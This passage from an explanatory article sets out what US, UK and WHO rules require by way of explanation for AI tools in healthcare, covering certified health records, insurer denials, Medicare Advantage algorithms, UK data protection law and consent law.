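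Separate federal rules cover certified electronic health records. A rule the health department finalised in December 2023 requires developers who supply predictive tools with these records to give users access to 31 items of information, including the tool's intended use, training data, validation and fairness. These items describe the tool as a whole, so explaining its advice for an individual patient would not meet the requirement. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement. A hospital that wants this information would be wise to require it in the purchase contract.

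Patients have firmer rights when an insurer refuses to pay. Federal rules for most private health plans require insurers to give the specific reasons for a denial in writing, in language the patient can understand. If the insurer decides a treatment isn't medically necessary, it must explain the clinical judgement or offer to do so free of charge. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer have also had to give doctors a specific reason when refusing advance approval for care other than drugs.

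Suppose software predicts that the woman will need 12 days of rehabilitation, and her insurer stops paying on day 12. A letter saying "You can now manage safely at home" would be plausible, but it wouldn't give the specific reason if nobody had assessed her. Under Medicare's guidance to Advantage plans, a plan may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but it can't end coverage based on the prediction alone and has to consider the patient's own condition.

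### United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

The UK has no law that specifically requires AI medical devices to explain their advice. The AI Airlock workshop and the Information Commissioner's guidance both favour explanations suited to the reader, but neither creates a legal duty to give one.

UK data protection law creates some duties for organisations that make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote these rules from February 2026. An organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply when the decision uses health data. People also keep their right to meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions. UK courts may consider the EU ruling on what that phrase means, but they don't have to follow it.

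Consent law may matter more in clinical practice. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a childbirth case, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. Applied to AI advice, the ruling would probably require a doctor to mention a known weakness in the software if a reasonable patient would consider it significant. It wouldn't obviously require the doctor to explain how the software reached its recommendation.

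The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health is the broadest standard, but it isn't binding. Under it, AI should be intelligible to developers, health professionals, patients, users and regulators, and explainable "to the extent possible" and to suit each audience's capacity to understand. The blood pressure sentence would be intelligible to all of them. But the guidance also calls for publishing enough information about a system before its deployment to allow public consultation and debate. To meet that standard, a supplier would have to disclose that the ward model uses the timing of blood tests, and a careful reader could then ask why the explanation doesn't mention it.
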